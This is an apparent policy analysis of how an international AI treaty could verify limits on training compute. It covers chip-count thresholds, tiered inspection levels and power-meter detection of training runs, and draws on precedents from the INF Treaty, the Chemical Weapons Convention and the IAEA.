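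One reader of the MIRI proposal argued online that its 16-chip threshold was too low. The largest known training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 16 H100s running at half speed would need almost 2,000 years to match. Because these runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader was willing to let an undeclared cluster reach the same level in 50 years. After allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the reader arrived at a threshold of about 64 chips.

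One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of run, since the MIRI draft is meant to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP and the reader was thinking of runs 500 times larger. The drafter also recommended assuming 8-bit precision, which halves the reader's 50 years to 25. Both calculations are correct for the runs they assume. Someone who thinks today's frontier models are safe to train again has no reason to insist on 16 chips. But a 64-chip cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so it is too large for anyone who accepts that limit. The reader's allowance for a tenfold improvement in algorithms is harder to defend, because that takes only about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year.

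### How fast the threshold would have to fall

The threefold figure for better algorithms is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Scher and colleagues apply it to clusters, reasoning that the largest permitted undeclared cluster would have to shrink to a third of its size each year to keep the same abilities out of reach. A 16-chip threshold would fall to about 5 chips after one year and below 1 after three.

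That estimate describes the past, and later ones vary enormously. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, drawing on work published between 2024 and 2026. MIRI wrote in late 2025 that recent data suggested a much faster trend than threefold, while Parshall was still using threefold as the current rate a year later. For a world with MIRI's research restrictions, Parshall adopts an assumption of 1.5-fold a year from earlier modeling by Rahman. Nobody has observed such a world, so that number is closer to a guess. These rates have very different consequences for a threshold that starts at 16:

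| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Falls below one chip after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.001 | 8 months |

Some of the high estimates may include savings from distillation that the low ones leave out. Those savings might shrink during a halt, because there would be no new, stronger models to copy. But a cheat could still copy the older models and keep getting closer to them with less hardware.

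MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so it allowed for some progress in the meantime by setting the ban at a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. At threefold progress a year, a developer would need about 15 months from that model's release in January 2025 to match it with a run inside the limit. The margin may therefore have disappeared in the spring of 2026, or sooner if progress is faster. Negotiators who copied the number from the draft today would adopt a weaker rule than MIRI proposed.

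### Slowing the drift

Lowering the threshold every year can't work for long because it can't go much below one chip, so the MIRI draft depends heavily on its research ban. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable partly because few people can do the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and unexpectedly good results would be a sign that methods had improved despite the ban.

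A halt lasting decades might require a very strict ban. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 1.5-fold a year, it would fall more than 3,000-fold in twenty years.

Barnett agrees that governments would probably need research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, but adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Barnett also rates continued algorithmic progress, one of the developments that could make restraint infeasible, as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can sometimes collect chips that have spread too widely, but they probably could not make researchers everywhere forget a published method.

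Barnett argues more broadly that no clear warning would come before the point of no return. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments might discover only afterwards that they had passed a critical threshold. Barnett concludes that they should act early and conservatively.

This is a good reason to start tracking chips before anyone agrees on a treaty, since tracking is useful whatever the threshold turns out to be. It helps less in choosing the threshold, because the same uncertainty could justify 16 chips, 8 or 1. The threshold also has a practical lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and they argue that the search for hidden sites reaches it first. If negotiators set the threshold lower than inspectors can check, honest owners will comply, but cheats will run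 little risk of being caught.

### Who can change the numbers

After a sudden advance on the scale of the transformer, about 2 chips could do the work that took 16 when the threshold was set. The MIRI draft provides for such cases. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general of the technical body can immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size that owners must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto approval.

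Thirty days is enough to stop a declared training run, because inspectors are already on site, but it is very short for finding hardware. When the agreement comes into force, the draft gives states 120 days to locate all their clusters above 16 chips and bring them into declared facilities. If owners had the same time to comply with an emergency cut, the cut would expire 90 days before their deadline, so anyone with a reason to resist could wait to see whether the Council acted.

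The EU AI Act has the opposite default. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Treaty drafters could similarly write in a schedule of yearly reductions that go ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop them. Either superpower could then block a delay, whereas under the MIRI draft it can block a cut. Governments might well find that hard to accept, especially with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. Making only the first one or two reductions automatic would at least cover the years in which the threshold still had room to fall.

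To lower the threshold, inspectors also need to know who owns the newly covered chips. If a treaty collects no information about clusters below 16, inspectors will have to start from nothing when the threshold drops to 8. Under the MIRI draft, states would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but they would not have to keep a formal register of these loose chips because Scher and colleagues expect few of them. Given how soon the threshold might have to move, a sales register seems worthwhile. It would put almost no burden on small buyers, and it would give inspectors a list of addresses when the threshold dropped.

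### Starting with the largest sites

The MIRI draft sets the same 120-day deadline for a building with 200,000 chips as for one with 20. Scher and colleagues also suggest a staged alternative. States would declare and consolidate all data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The largest sites are easy to find and intelligence agencies probably already know about them, so inspectors could start there while building the capacity to look for the rest.

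Staging would be an improvement for the big sites, because a government tempted to finish one last large run would have less time to do it unobserved. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, a cluster of 90,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days, which is about 15 times the compute used for GPT-4. In the full 120 days, it could perform about three times as much.

The danger in staging comes from small sites, which are the easiest to hide and would get the longest warning. Scher and colleagues admit that staging could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. The owner of 2,000 H100s would have more than 40 days' notice, and a determined crew could probably truck away the 250 eight-chip servers that hold them in less time than that. The actual warning would be even longer, because public negotiations would take months or years. Barnett expects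 that some states might stockpile chips before a ban they saw coming.

Drafters could reduce this risk by staging the inspections but not the declarations. Everyone who owns more than 16 chips would file a declaration on the same early date, and nobody could move chips without notice from then on. Inspectors would start with the largest sites and work down. The MIRI draft already forbids states to hide chips or split up clusters to escape the rules, and it requires 14 days' notice of transfers. The notice rule would still depend on records made before the treaty, since inspectors can't tell that a server has moved if they never knew where it was. They could compare the declarations with sales records from chip makers and distributors.

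Scher and colleagues cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent for starting with what states can verify. The treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and the United States kept testing underground until 1992. Drafters who leave small clusters for a later stage would therefore be wise to include the date of that stage in the treaty.

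## What inspectors do at each level, from declaration to continuous monitoring

An owner who declares a cluster tells the treaty body only that it exists. The treaty must define the owner's other obligations. On the five-level scale used here, these range from filling in a form to asking a resident inspector for permission to start a training run.

### Level 1: the register

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed register. Each state would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where they exist and a description of how the chips are connected. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would still count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction, so an owner couldn't report working chips as faulty and secretly move them elsewhere.

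At the declaration level, inspectors only read the chip register each state submits. They can check that no serial number appears in two countries and that the changes since the last version match the transfers the state announced. A register that passes these checks may still be false, but it commits the state to a specific account, which makes a lie easier to expose later. If customs officers find a chip in a warehouse 2,000 kilometers from its registered location, the owner has to explain the discrepancy.

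Level 1 requires the owner to give inspectors very little access. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing. They point out that a rival could use the chips' locations as military targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

### Level 2: checks from a distance

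At level 2, the operator also supplies electricity records, and inspectors compare the register with evidence from third parties. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server vendors such as Dell and Lenovo. International inspectors would need to check only samples of these records.

The most useful evidence depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. They rate sales records as very useful to international inspectors at every size down to 16. At level 2, inspectors of small sites therefore mostly read sales records such as invoices.

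Power records can help show what kind of data center a building is. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), a rack in a traditional facility generally draws 7 to 10 kilowatts, while one in an AI data center can draw 30 to 100. A building with 200 racks and a 10-megawatt supply has up to 50 kilowatts available per rack, so it is probably not a traditional facility.

If everything matches, inspectors know that the declared quantities are roughly right, within a wide margin. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about a megawatt before cooling. Another 100 chips, six times MIRI's declaration threshold, would add only a tenth to that, and the owner could plausibly attribute the increase to cooling.

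Inspectors can also learn almost nothing from ordinary electricity records about what the chips are computing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a load that stays near full power for days or months, which looks like a steady industrial customer in hourly data. A data hall running inference around the clock could produce much the same records.

### Level 3: visits

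On-site visits are the first level at which outside inspectors enter the building. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors would check each chip's identifier, the site's total capacity and security, signs of tampering, and records of large training runs. The paper's precedent is New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty that allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, each limited to specific tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report says that such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology.

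Inspectors can catch large removals of chips by opening a random sample of servers, but this method is poor at catching small ones. A hall with 10,000 chips has 1,250 eight-chip servers. Suppose the owner has replaced 62 of them, about 5 percent, with empty cases. Inspectors who open 58 servers at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty case. If only six are empty, they would need to open about 490 for the same chance. Those six servers would have held 48 chips, three times the MIRI threshold.

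The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear equipment to show whether anyone has opened it, and AI inspectors could do the same with server cases and network ports. After one thorough count of the hardware, they would mainly need to check that the seals were intact rather than recount everything.

A clean visit shows that the right chips were in the right place that day, but it is much weaker evidence about the preceding months. Wasil and colleagues think visits could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity, and they note that an owner might doctor the logs. On MIRI's assumptions, a hall with 10,000 chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, which fits easily between two quarterly visits. Visits work better at sites without the fast links that large runs need.

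### Level 4: instruments that stay

Level 4 covers the time between visits. The simplest instruments are cameras that watch for chips entering or leaving. The IAEA has long experience with such surveillance, and Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need the operator's log of jobs and some way to check it. Baker and colleagues describe three signs that a log is incomplete: the declared jobs take longer than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power and heat is wrong for that kind of work. Inspectors would also rerun parts of randomly chosen declared jobs. If 5 percent of the entries were false, about 60 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. An operator might still be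 able to pass this check with fake records of a computation that never took place, and researchers have not yet developed reliable tests for this.

Other instruments would monitor activity inside the cluster. Network taps record a random sample of the data that passes between chips. The most thorough version requires redesigned hardware next to the chips, and taps further away capture less of the traffic. On-chip mechanisms would make each chip run only approved system software, which would log the chip's work. Baker and colleagues expect these mechanisms to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but existing chips may be too insecure and might need replacing. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

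Separate sensors avoid that expense because technicians can add them to existing servers. A small margin of error might require one sensor per chip, which means making and installing millions. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

A clean result at level 4 means that the log accounts for nearly all the work the chips could have done. If the available methods can't provide that assurance, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. This requirement gives owners a strong incentive to cooperate, but it could be very expensive for an honest owner whose equipment is hard to monitor. The owner also has to give foreign inspectors a continuous record of the site's activity, even if the instruments hide most of the content.

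### Recognizing training from a power meter

Level 4 inspections would be much easier if one cheap instrument could distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that using power draw for this would probably be difficult against a determined state. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, got encouraging results with a single meter on a facility's electricity supply. In their setup, the inspectors own the meter and the operator can't tamper with it.

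The method relies on a regular rhythm in power use during training. When many chips train one model, they all compute, exchange their results, then compute again. Power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm because the system constantly adds and removes users' requests.

The training rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links get congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues cut five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured the strength of each frequency in each piece. Their program then searched for the strongest frequency that shifts only gradually from one piece to the next, a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It reports training if that drifting frequency stands out enough from the rest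 of the signal.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated all their data. They took the training part from a published model based on measurements of real equipment. They built the inference part themselves, from what is known about how such systems schedule their work, and have not checked it against real readings. They compared a data center that mostly trained models with one that mostly ran inference. Both also ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, which used a tenth of the power.

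The program detected 96 to 100 percent of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. Detection was lowest for the runs with the most drift. A simpler fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, so the hourly records used at level 2 would be useless for detecting training runs this way.

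Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Most barely worked, except for varying the amount of computing between exchanges. The strongest version of this hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute windows. The program still caught 87 percent of these runs by combining evidence from many windows over a full day, while keeping false alarms to about one in a thousand. Running the meter for longer would have caught almost none of the rest.

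This disguise makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a very small model, reaching the same result took 93 percent more compute. Kimpson and colleagues therefore call hiding expensive, which is fair for a frontier run that already occupies a huge cluster for months but less convincing for a run near MIRI's limit. With the same overhead, a 10,000-chip hall that needed 28 hours for 10²⁴ FLOP would need 54, and the extra day would probably not deter a government that had decided to cheat.

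The other limits matter more for a treaty. The meter detects a regular rhythm, which some permitted work also has, such as processing a large batch of documents with an existing model. Small training runs that the treaty allows would also set it off, and it can't measure a run's size. An operator could install batteries that flatten the load, perhaps only because the local grid requires it. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or one on the batteries themselves. Kimpson and colleagues also did not test training methods in which the chips work out of step.

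Until someone repeats the study in a working data center, inspectors can best use a meter like this as an alarm that prompts them to ask for the job log. It would be most useful at a site declared as inference-only, where any sign of training needs an explanation.

### Level 5: permission to train

In the MIRI draft, a developer planning to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first report the run to the treaty body and submit all the code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved methods. The run can begin once both sides agree in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for changes. The treaty body can later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

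A signed approval shows that the plan is acceptable, but inspectors still need the level 4 instruments to confirm that the cluster is running the approved code. They could also misjudge the plan, since a new training method may look like a harmless variation on an old one.

Level 5 requires by far the most access. Inspectors may not take away storage devices or data, but they will have seen the code, and a rival's inspectors could learn a good deal from it. Approval might also take longer than the run itself, since ten thousand chips can perform 10²² FLOP in 17 minutes. The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and a laboratory that runs many experiments would probably need a similar exception.

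Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for this kind of presence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers may slaughter animals only when government inspectors are there to oversee it. In both cases, though, the inspectors work for the country's own government.

### The INF Treaty's factory gates

Rivals have accepted each other's inspectors for years at a time. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. From July 1988, American inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor factory in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed this for 13 years. START, a treaty on long-range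 missiles, later extended the American mission, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

The two countries began with less intrusive methods. According to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), they first relied on satellites and other remote sensors, and only later added data exchanges and on-site inspections. An AI treaty might move up the levels in a similar way.

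Votkinsk made other missiles besides the banned SS-20, so the American inspectors had to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones as they left the plant. The treaty let them weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory. An account on the Federation of American Scientists website describes the X-ray system, CargoScan, which examined missiles inside their rail cars. During the first year, questions from Votkinsk went to both governments and then to a commission in Geneva. The two sides signed a detailed agreement on equipment and procedures only in December 1989, about 17 months after monitoring began. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have more instruments to argue about, and the hardware they monitored would change much faster.

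Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons, explains that inspectors watch missile factories because the missiles are designed to be very hard to find afterwards. The same argument supports cameras at data-center doors, because a chip is much easier to count there than after someone has hidden it. Gate monitoring is a weaker precedent for checking what the chips compute, because a trained model can leave through a cable or in someone's pocket, while a missile has to leave by road or rail. INF inspectors also had no power to approve what the factory made, so the treaty is a precedent for level 5's resident inspectors but not for its permission requirement.

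NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records that the United States raised concerns about Russian violations of the INF Treaty from at least 2013 and withdrew from it in 2019. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the dispute is not evidence that they failed. It does suggest that an AI treaty meant to last for decades should keep its inspections going for as long as the treaty is in force.

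### Matching levels to cluster sizes

The table below is illustrative, and no published proposal assigns levels in this way. It uses MIRI's assumptions about speed to show how long the largest cluster in each group would need to complete each of two runs that a treaty might ban. The 10²⁴ limit is MIRI's. The 10²⁶ limit is the size at which the Californian and New York laws begin to apply, and it is used here as if it were a ban.

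| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Illustrative level | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1,000 | 1, with level 2 checks on a random sample | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3, with a visit every 90 days | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Over 100,000 | 5 if it trains models, otherwise 4 | Under 2.8 hours | Under 12 days |

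These levels are reasonable if the banned run is 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of just under 10,000 chips would need 116 days, so inspectors who came every 90 days would arrive at least once during the run. They would still have to recognize the run, and the owner might pause it for the day. Larger clusters could finish between visits, so they need permanent instruments.

The same levels would be far too weak under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator of a cluster of just under 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in 12 days, having filed only a register. Quarterly visits would be frequent enough only for clusters of up to about 130 chips.

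This largely explains why MIRI's rule varies so much less with cluster size. The draft requires continuous on-site verification of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The methods may vary, and a military data center might have more automated instruments and fewer foreign visitors, but a form or an occasional visit alone would not be enough.

Another good argument for this, from MIRI, is that heavy monitoring of large sites encourages a cheat to spread a training run across many small ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of several clusters with about 5,000 chips each, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. A flat rule also gives owners only one threshold to stay under.

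The main objection is the amount of work, since there may be tens of thousands of small sites and most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed still need years of research. Until then, continuous verification would rely heavily on human inspectors, and those watching a university's server room could not also watch a hall with 50,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would move clusters of under about 1,000 chips into shared, monitored buildings to reduce the number of sites. They also suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any cluster within 12 hours. This would make the inspectors' job manageable, but thousands of small owners would have to give up their server rooms.

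If negotiators accept the 10²⁴ limit, they will find it hard to avoid something close to MIRI's rule, perhaps with a lighter level for clusters between 16 and 130 chips. If they choose 10²⁶, permanent instruments on a 100-chip cluster would be wasteful, because the cluster would need more than 30 years to finish a banned run on its own. But they would need a way to deal with owners of many such clusters.

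### What moves a site up or down

A site's size should set its starting inspection level, and the treaty should say in advance what can change that level. The simplest reason to change it is growth. The MIRI draft requires the treaty body to approve every transfer of chips, so if a site with 8,000 chips ordered another 4,000, inspectors could insist on installing their instruments before the new chips arrived.

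Unexplained power use calls for more caution because it can have many innocent explanations. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks on the point in question. If doubt remained, inspectors could ask for a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty. The MIRI draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. A 10,000-chip cluster could complete MIRI's banned run four times in five days, so inspectors at a site of that size should have access to the meters and logs while they wait for the answer.

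A late declaration could be an administrative mistake or a way to buy time. A proportionate response would be to move the site up one level until inspectors have visited it and confirmed the register. This should happen automatically. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can order additional monitoring after it finds a violation, but either superpower could block the order. If the treaty itself required a visit when a register is 30 days late, inspectors could go without anyone first alleging a violation.

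A clean record should earn an owner limited relief from inspection. At level 1, it means only that the paperwork was in order. At level 3, it could justify a visit every 180 days instead of every 90, but if training runs are limited to 10²⁶ operations, this is safe only for clusters below about 6,400 chips, because larger ones could finish a banned run between visits. At level 4, a 100,000-chip cluster could finish a banned run in 12 days, however long its owner has complied.

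A site can also move down a level by getting smaller or by removing the fast links between its chips. It should have to stay that way for some time, perhaps a year, before its level falls. Otherwise, an owner could send chips away before an inspection and bring them back afterwards.

### Sites just under the line

Any system of levels gives owners a reason to stay just below the next one. In the illustration, an owner with 99,000 chips in one building would be at level 4. If the owner spread them across eleven buildings with 9,000 each, every building would be at level 3 and would get a visit every 90 days. The chips in all eleven buildings, if they worked together efficiently, could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

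The MIRI draft's ban on splitting up clusters would cover this, but an inspector may struggle to prove why a company chose eleven buildings, since land and electricity are often easier to find in small amounts. The buildings might also lack a fast connection on the day of the visit and get one a week later.

Adding up all of an owner's chips means inspectors don't need to determine why the owner spread them across sites. If a company controls more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, each of its sites with more than 1,000 would be at level 4. The 1,000-chip cutoff keeps the company's small offices from needing permanent instruments, though inspectors would have to lower it for a company with a suspicious number of sites just below it, at 990 chips for example.

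Companies could respond by dividing the chips among subsidiaries or friendly firms, so the treaty should count together all chips under the same ultimate control. Even this may not stop a government from cheating, because it can direct companies that have no formal connection with each other. Inspectors therefore also need a total for each country. That total can't set the inspection level of every site, or a laboratory in Ohio would face resident inspectors because Microsoft has large data centers elsewhere in the United States. It could instead determine how many surprise visits the country's smaller sites receive, depending on how the treaty divides visits among countries.

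Drafters can also reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest setting thresholds lower than the size that causes concern, for example at half, so that two violations just below the threshold don't add up to a large one. An owner with three such sites could still exceed the size that causes concern. Within level 3, the number of visits could rise steadily with size, at one a year for every 2,500 chips, up to the four a year in the illustration. An owner who stopped at 4,900 chips would then gain almost nothing over one who had 5,000. Drafters can't smooth the step to level 4 in the same way, because a site either has permanent instruments or it doesn't. Inspectors should therefore look most carefully at sites just below 10,000 chips.

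## Dividing inspection effort by formula or by judgment about each state

A treaty that covers many countries will have more sites than its inspectors can visit, so it needs a way to divide the visits among countries. Under capacity-based allocation, the treaty sets a published formula that divides them according to the sites or chips each state declares. Under state-level judgment, the inspectorate assesses each state as a whole and sends inspectors where it thinks they are most needed. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies mainly on a formula for ordinary chemical plants, while the IAEA has been moving from a formula toward judgment.

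### The chance of finding a violation

Suppose a country has N sites, r of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors make n visits at random. The chance that they reach at least one violating site is roughly:

Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − r/N)ⁿ

If 4 of 400 sites are in violation and inspectors make 20 random visits, the chance that they visit at least one violating site is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If only one site is in violation, the chance is the share of sites visited, here 5 percent.

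Each extra visit adds a little less than the one before. With four violating sites, another 20 visits would add 15 percentage points, and a 90 percent chance would require visits to 175 of the 400 sites. (The formula gives 229, because it lets inspectors draw the same site twice. It is accurate only when they visit a small share of the sites.)

The formula also assumes that inspectors who reach a violating site notice the violation. If they miss half of the violations, the 18 percent falls to about 10 percent. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyzes agreements with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go on before detection comes too late to be useful. If that time is six months, only the visits within those six months count, which is 10 of the year's 20.

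*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* concludes that inspectors should divide their effort between two countries in a fixed way when each additional unit of effort adds less than the last. When each unit adds more than the last, they should concentrate on one country, chosen at random. Random site visits have shrinking returns, while an audit that reveals nothing until inspectors have seen most of a company's records would have growing returns.

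Inspectors can do some checks remotely. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A slow reply would suggest that the chip may be busy with an unreported training run. If this worked, inspectors could make thousands of checks a day, but only on chips they already knew about.

### How much detection is enough to deter

Inspectors don't need to catch every violation if the prospect of getting caught stops governments from trying. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition. A state gets nothing extra for following the rules, a gain if it cheats undetected, and a penalty if inspectors detect it. Cheating then pays only if:

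Detection probability < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

To deter cheating, inspectors need a 50 percent chance of detecting it if the gain equals the penalty, but only 20 percent if the penalty is four times the gain. The same reasoning applies to fare dodgers on Munich's public transport, where the share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, inspectors would check one passenger in twenty.

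Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar condition to a pause in frontier AI development by two rival countries. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and the open race that follows if the advance is discovered is worth 1.0. Compared with cooperating, a country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating.

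That is encouragingly low, but it also means a government that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The result depends on payoffs Gan chose for illustration, and a real government might value a lead in AI far more. Under Gan's assumptions, cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would require about six times as much monitoring, at roughly three and a half times the cost either country would accept.

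In Gan's model, countries leave the agreement if monitoring costs them more than they gain from cooperating. Their computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up faster and inspectors would have less time to notice. In the main example, the agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. An inspectorate that wastes visits could therefore shorten the treaty.

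### The chemical weapons formula

The Chemical Weapons Convention begins by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with a fourth category for other chemical plants. According to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the criteria were toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial usefulness. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses to make plastics.

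A plant's obligations then depend on how many tonnes it makes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare a site if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, but inspectors visit only sites that make more than 200 tonnes. A site that makes 100 tonnes is in effect at level 1 on the scale used here, where the owner only files a declaration. In the fourth category, the declaration threshold is 200 tonnes for most organic chemicals, but 30 tonnes for those containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common ingredients of chemical weapons.

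The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, selects these sites by weighted random draw. The weights account for fair geographical spread and what the OPCW knows about each site. In the fourth category, they can also account for proposals from member states. No site gets more than two routine visits a year under either set of rules. A visit lasts up to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and the state gets at least 120 hours' notice.

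The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits the combined number of inspections at each country's Schedule 3 and fourth-category plants. The yearly limit is three inspections plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower, so it stops rising once a country declares 340 sites. The limit does not apply to challenge inspections.

Under the OPCW's rules, governments can calculate the most inspection they could face, and OPCW staff don't have to say which governments they distrust. The five-day notice period would work badly for AI, though. Chemical inspectors can take samples, and traces of a forbidden substance may survive five days of cleaning, but a data center operator could use that time to finish a job, wipe the chips and put back any missing servers.

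### The IAEA's assessment of each state

The IAEA used to depend on a formula too. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes criteria from the late 1980s that set the frequency and intensity of inspections by type of facility and by the type and amount of nuclear material. Inspectors aimed to detect the sudden removal of a bomb's worth of material within one month if it was ready for weapons use, three months if it was irradiated, and a year if it needed much more processing. The criteria also set target detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent, with higher targets for more dangerous material.

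Under the newer state-level concept, analysts start with the country. They work out every technically plausible way in which it could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting spent fuel from a declared reactor and reprocessing it at a secret plant. They then decide which steps matter most and choose inspections to cover them. Six factors shape the plan:

- the state's type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has already drawn about it
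- its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use particular inspection methods there
- the nature and extent of its cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's experience of inspecting it

The main benefit of judging each state individually is that inspectors can concentrate on gaps rather than repeat the same routine everywhere. By 2014, the IAEA had tailored plans for 53 states in which it had found no sign of diverted or undeclared material. These states held 75 percent of all the material under safeguards but took only about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states had not brought into force the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. They held 2 percent of the material but took more than 20 percent of the budget, at least 15 times as much per unit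 of material as the first group.

Judgment may not fully explain these figures. Inspecting any country involves some fixed costs, however little material it holds, and the 55 also included Iran, which the IAEA was investigating intensively. Better evidence for the state-level concept comes from the IAEA's report that evaluating all available information about a state had uncovered material or activities the state should have declared in a number of cases, though it did not say how many.

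An AI inspectorate could do the same analysis for each country, examining how someone there might obtain a forbidden model, whether by misusing a declared cluster, building a hidden one, renting chips abroad or improving a downloaded model with the outputs of a stronger one. A country with few chips but excellent engineers might then get more attention than its hardware alone would justify.

### Russia's objection and the IAEA's reply

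Inspectors who judge countries can also be biased. At IAEA board meetings from 2012, governments, particularly Russia, asked whether using information from third parties would make the system biased and subjective, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). Governments also asked whether the IAEA could collect and vet all the data it would need.

The IAEA wrote its August 2014 document partly to answer such questions. It promised that the six factors would be factual and exclude political considerations, and that it would analyze possible routes to a bomb without guessing a state's intentions. An internal committee would review each plan. Most information would still come from the states and from inspections, and the IAEA would check tips from outsiders and ask the state for clarification where appropriate. The IAEA also said it did not aim to shift effort from one group of states to another.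 If it keeps to that, most of the gain has to come from using inspectors better within each country.

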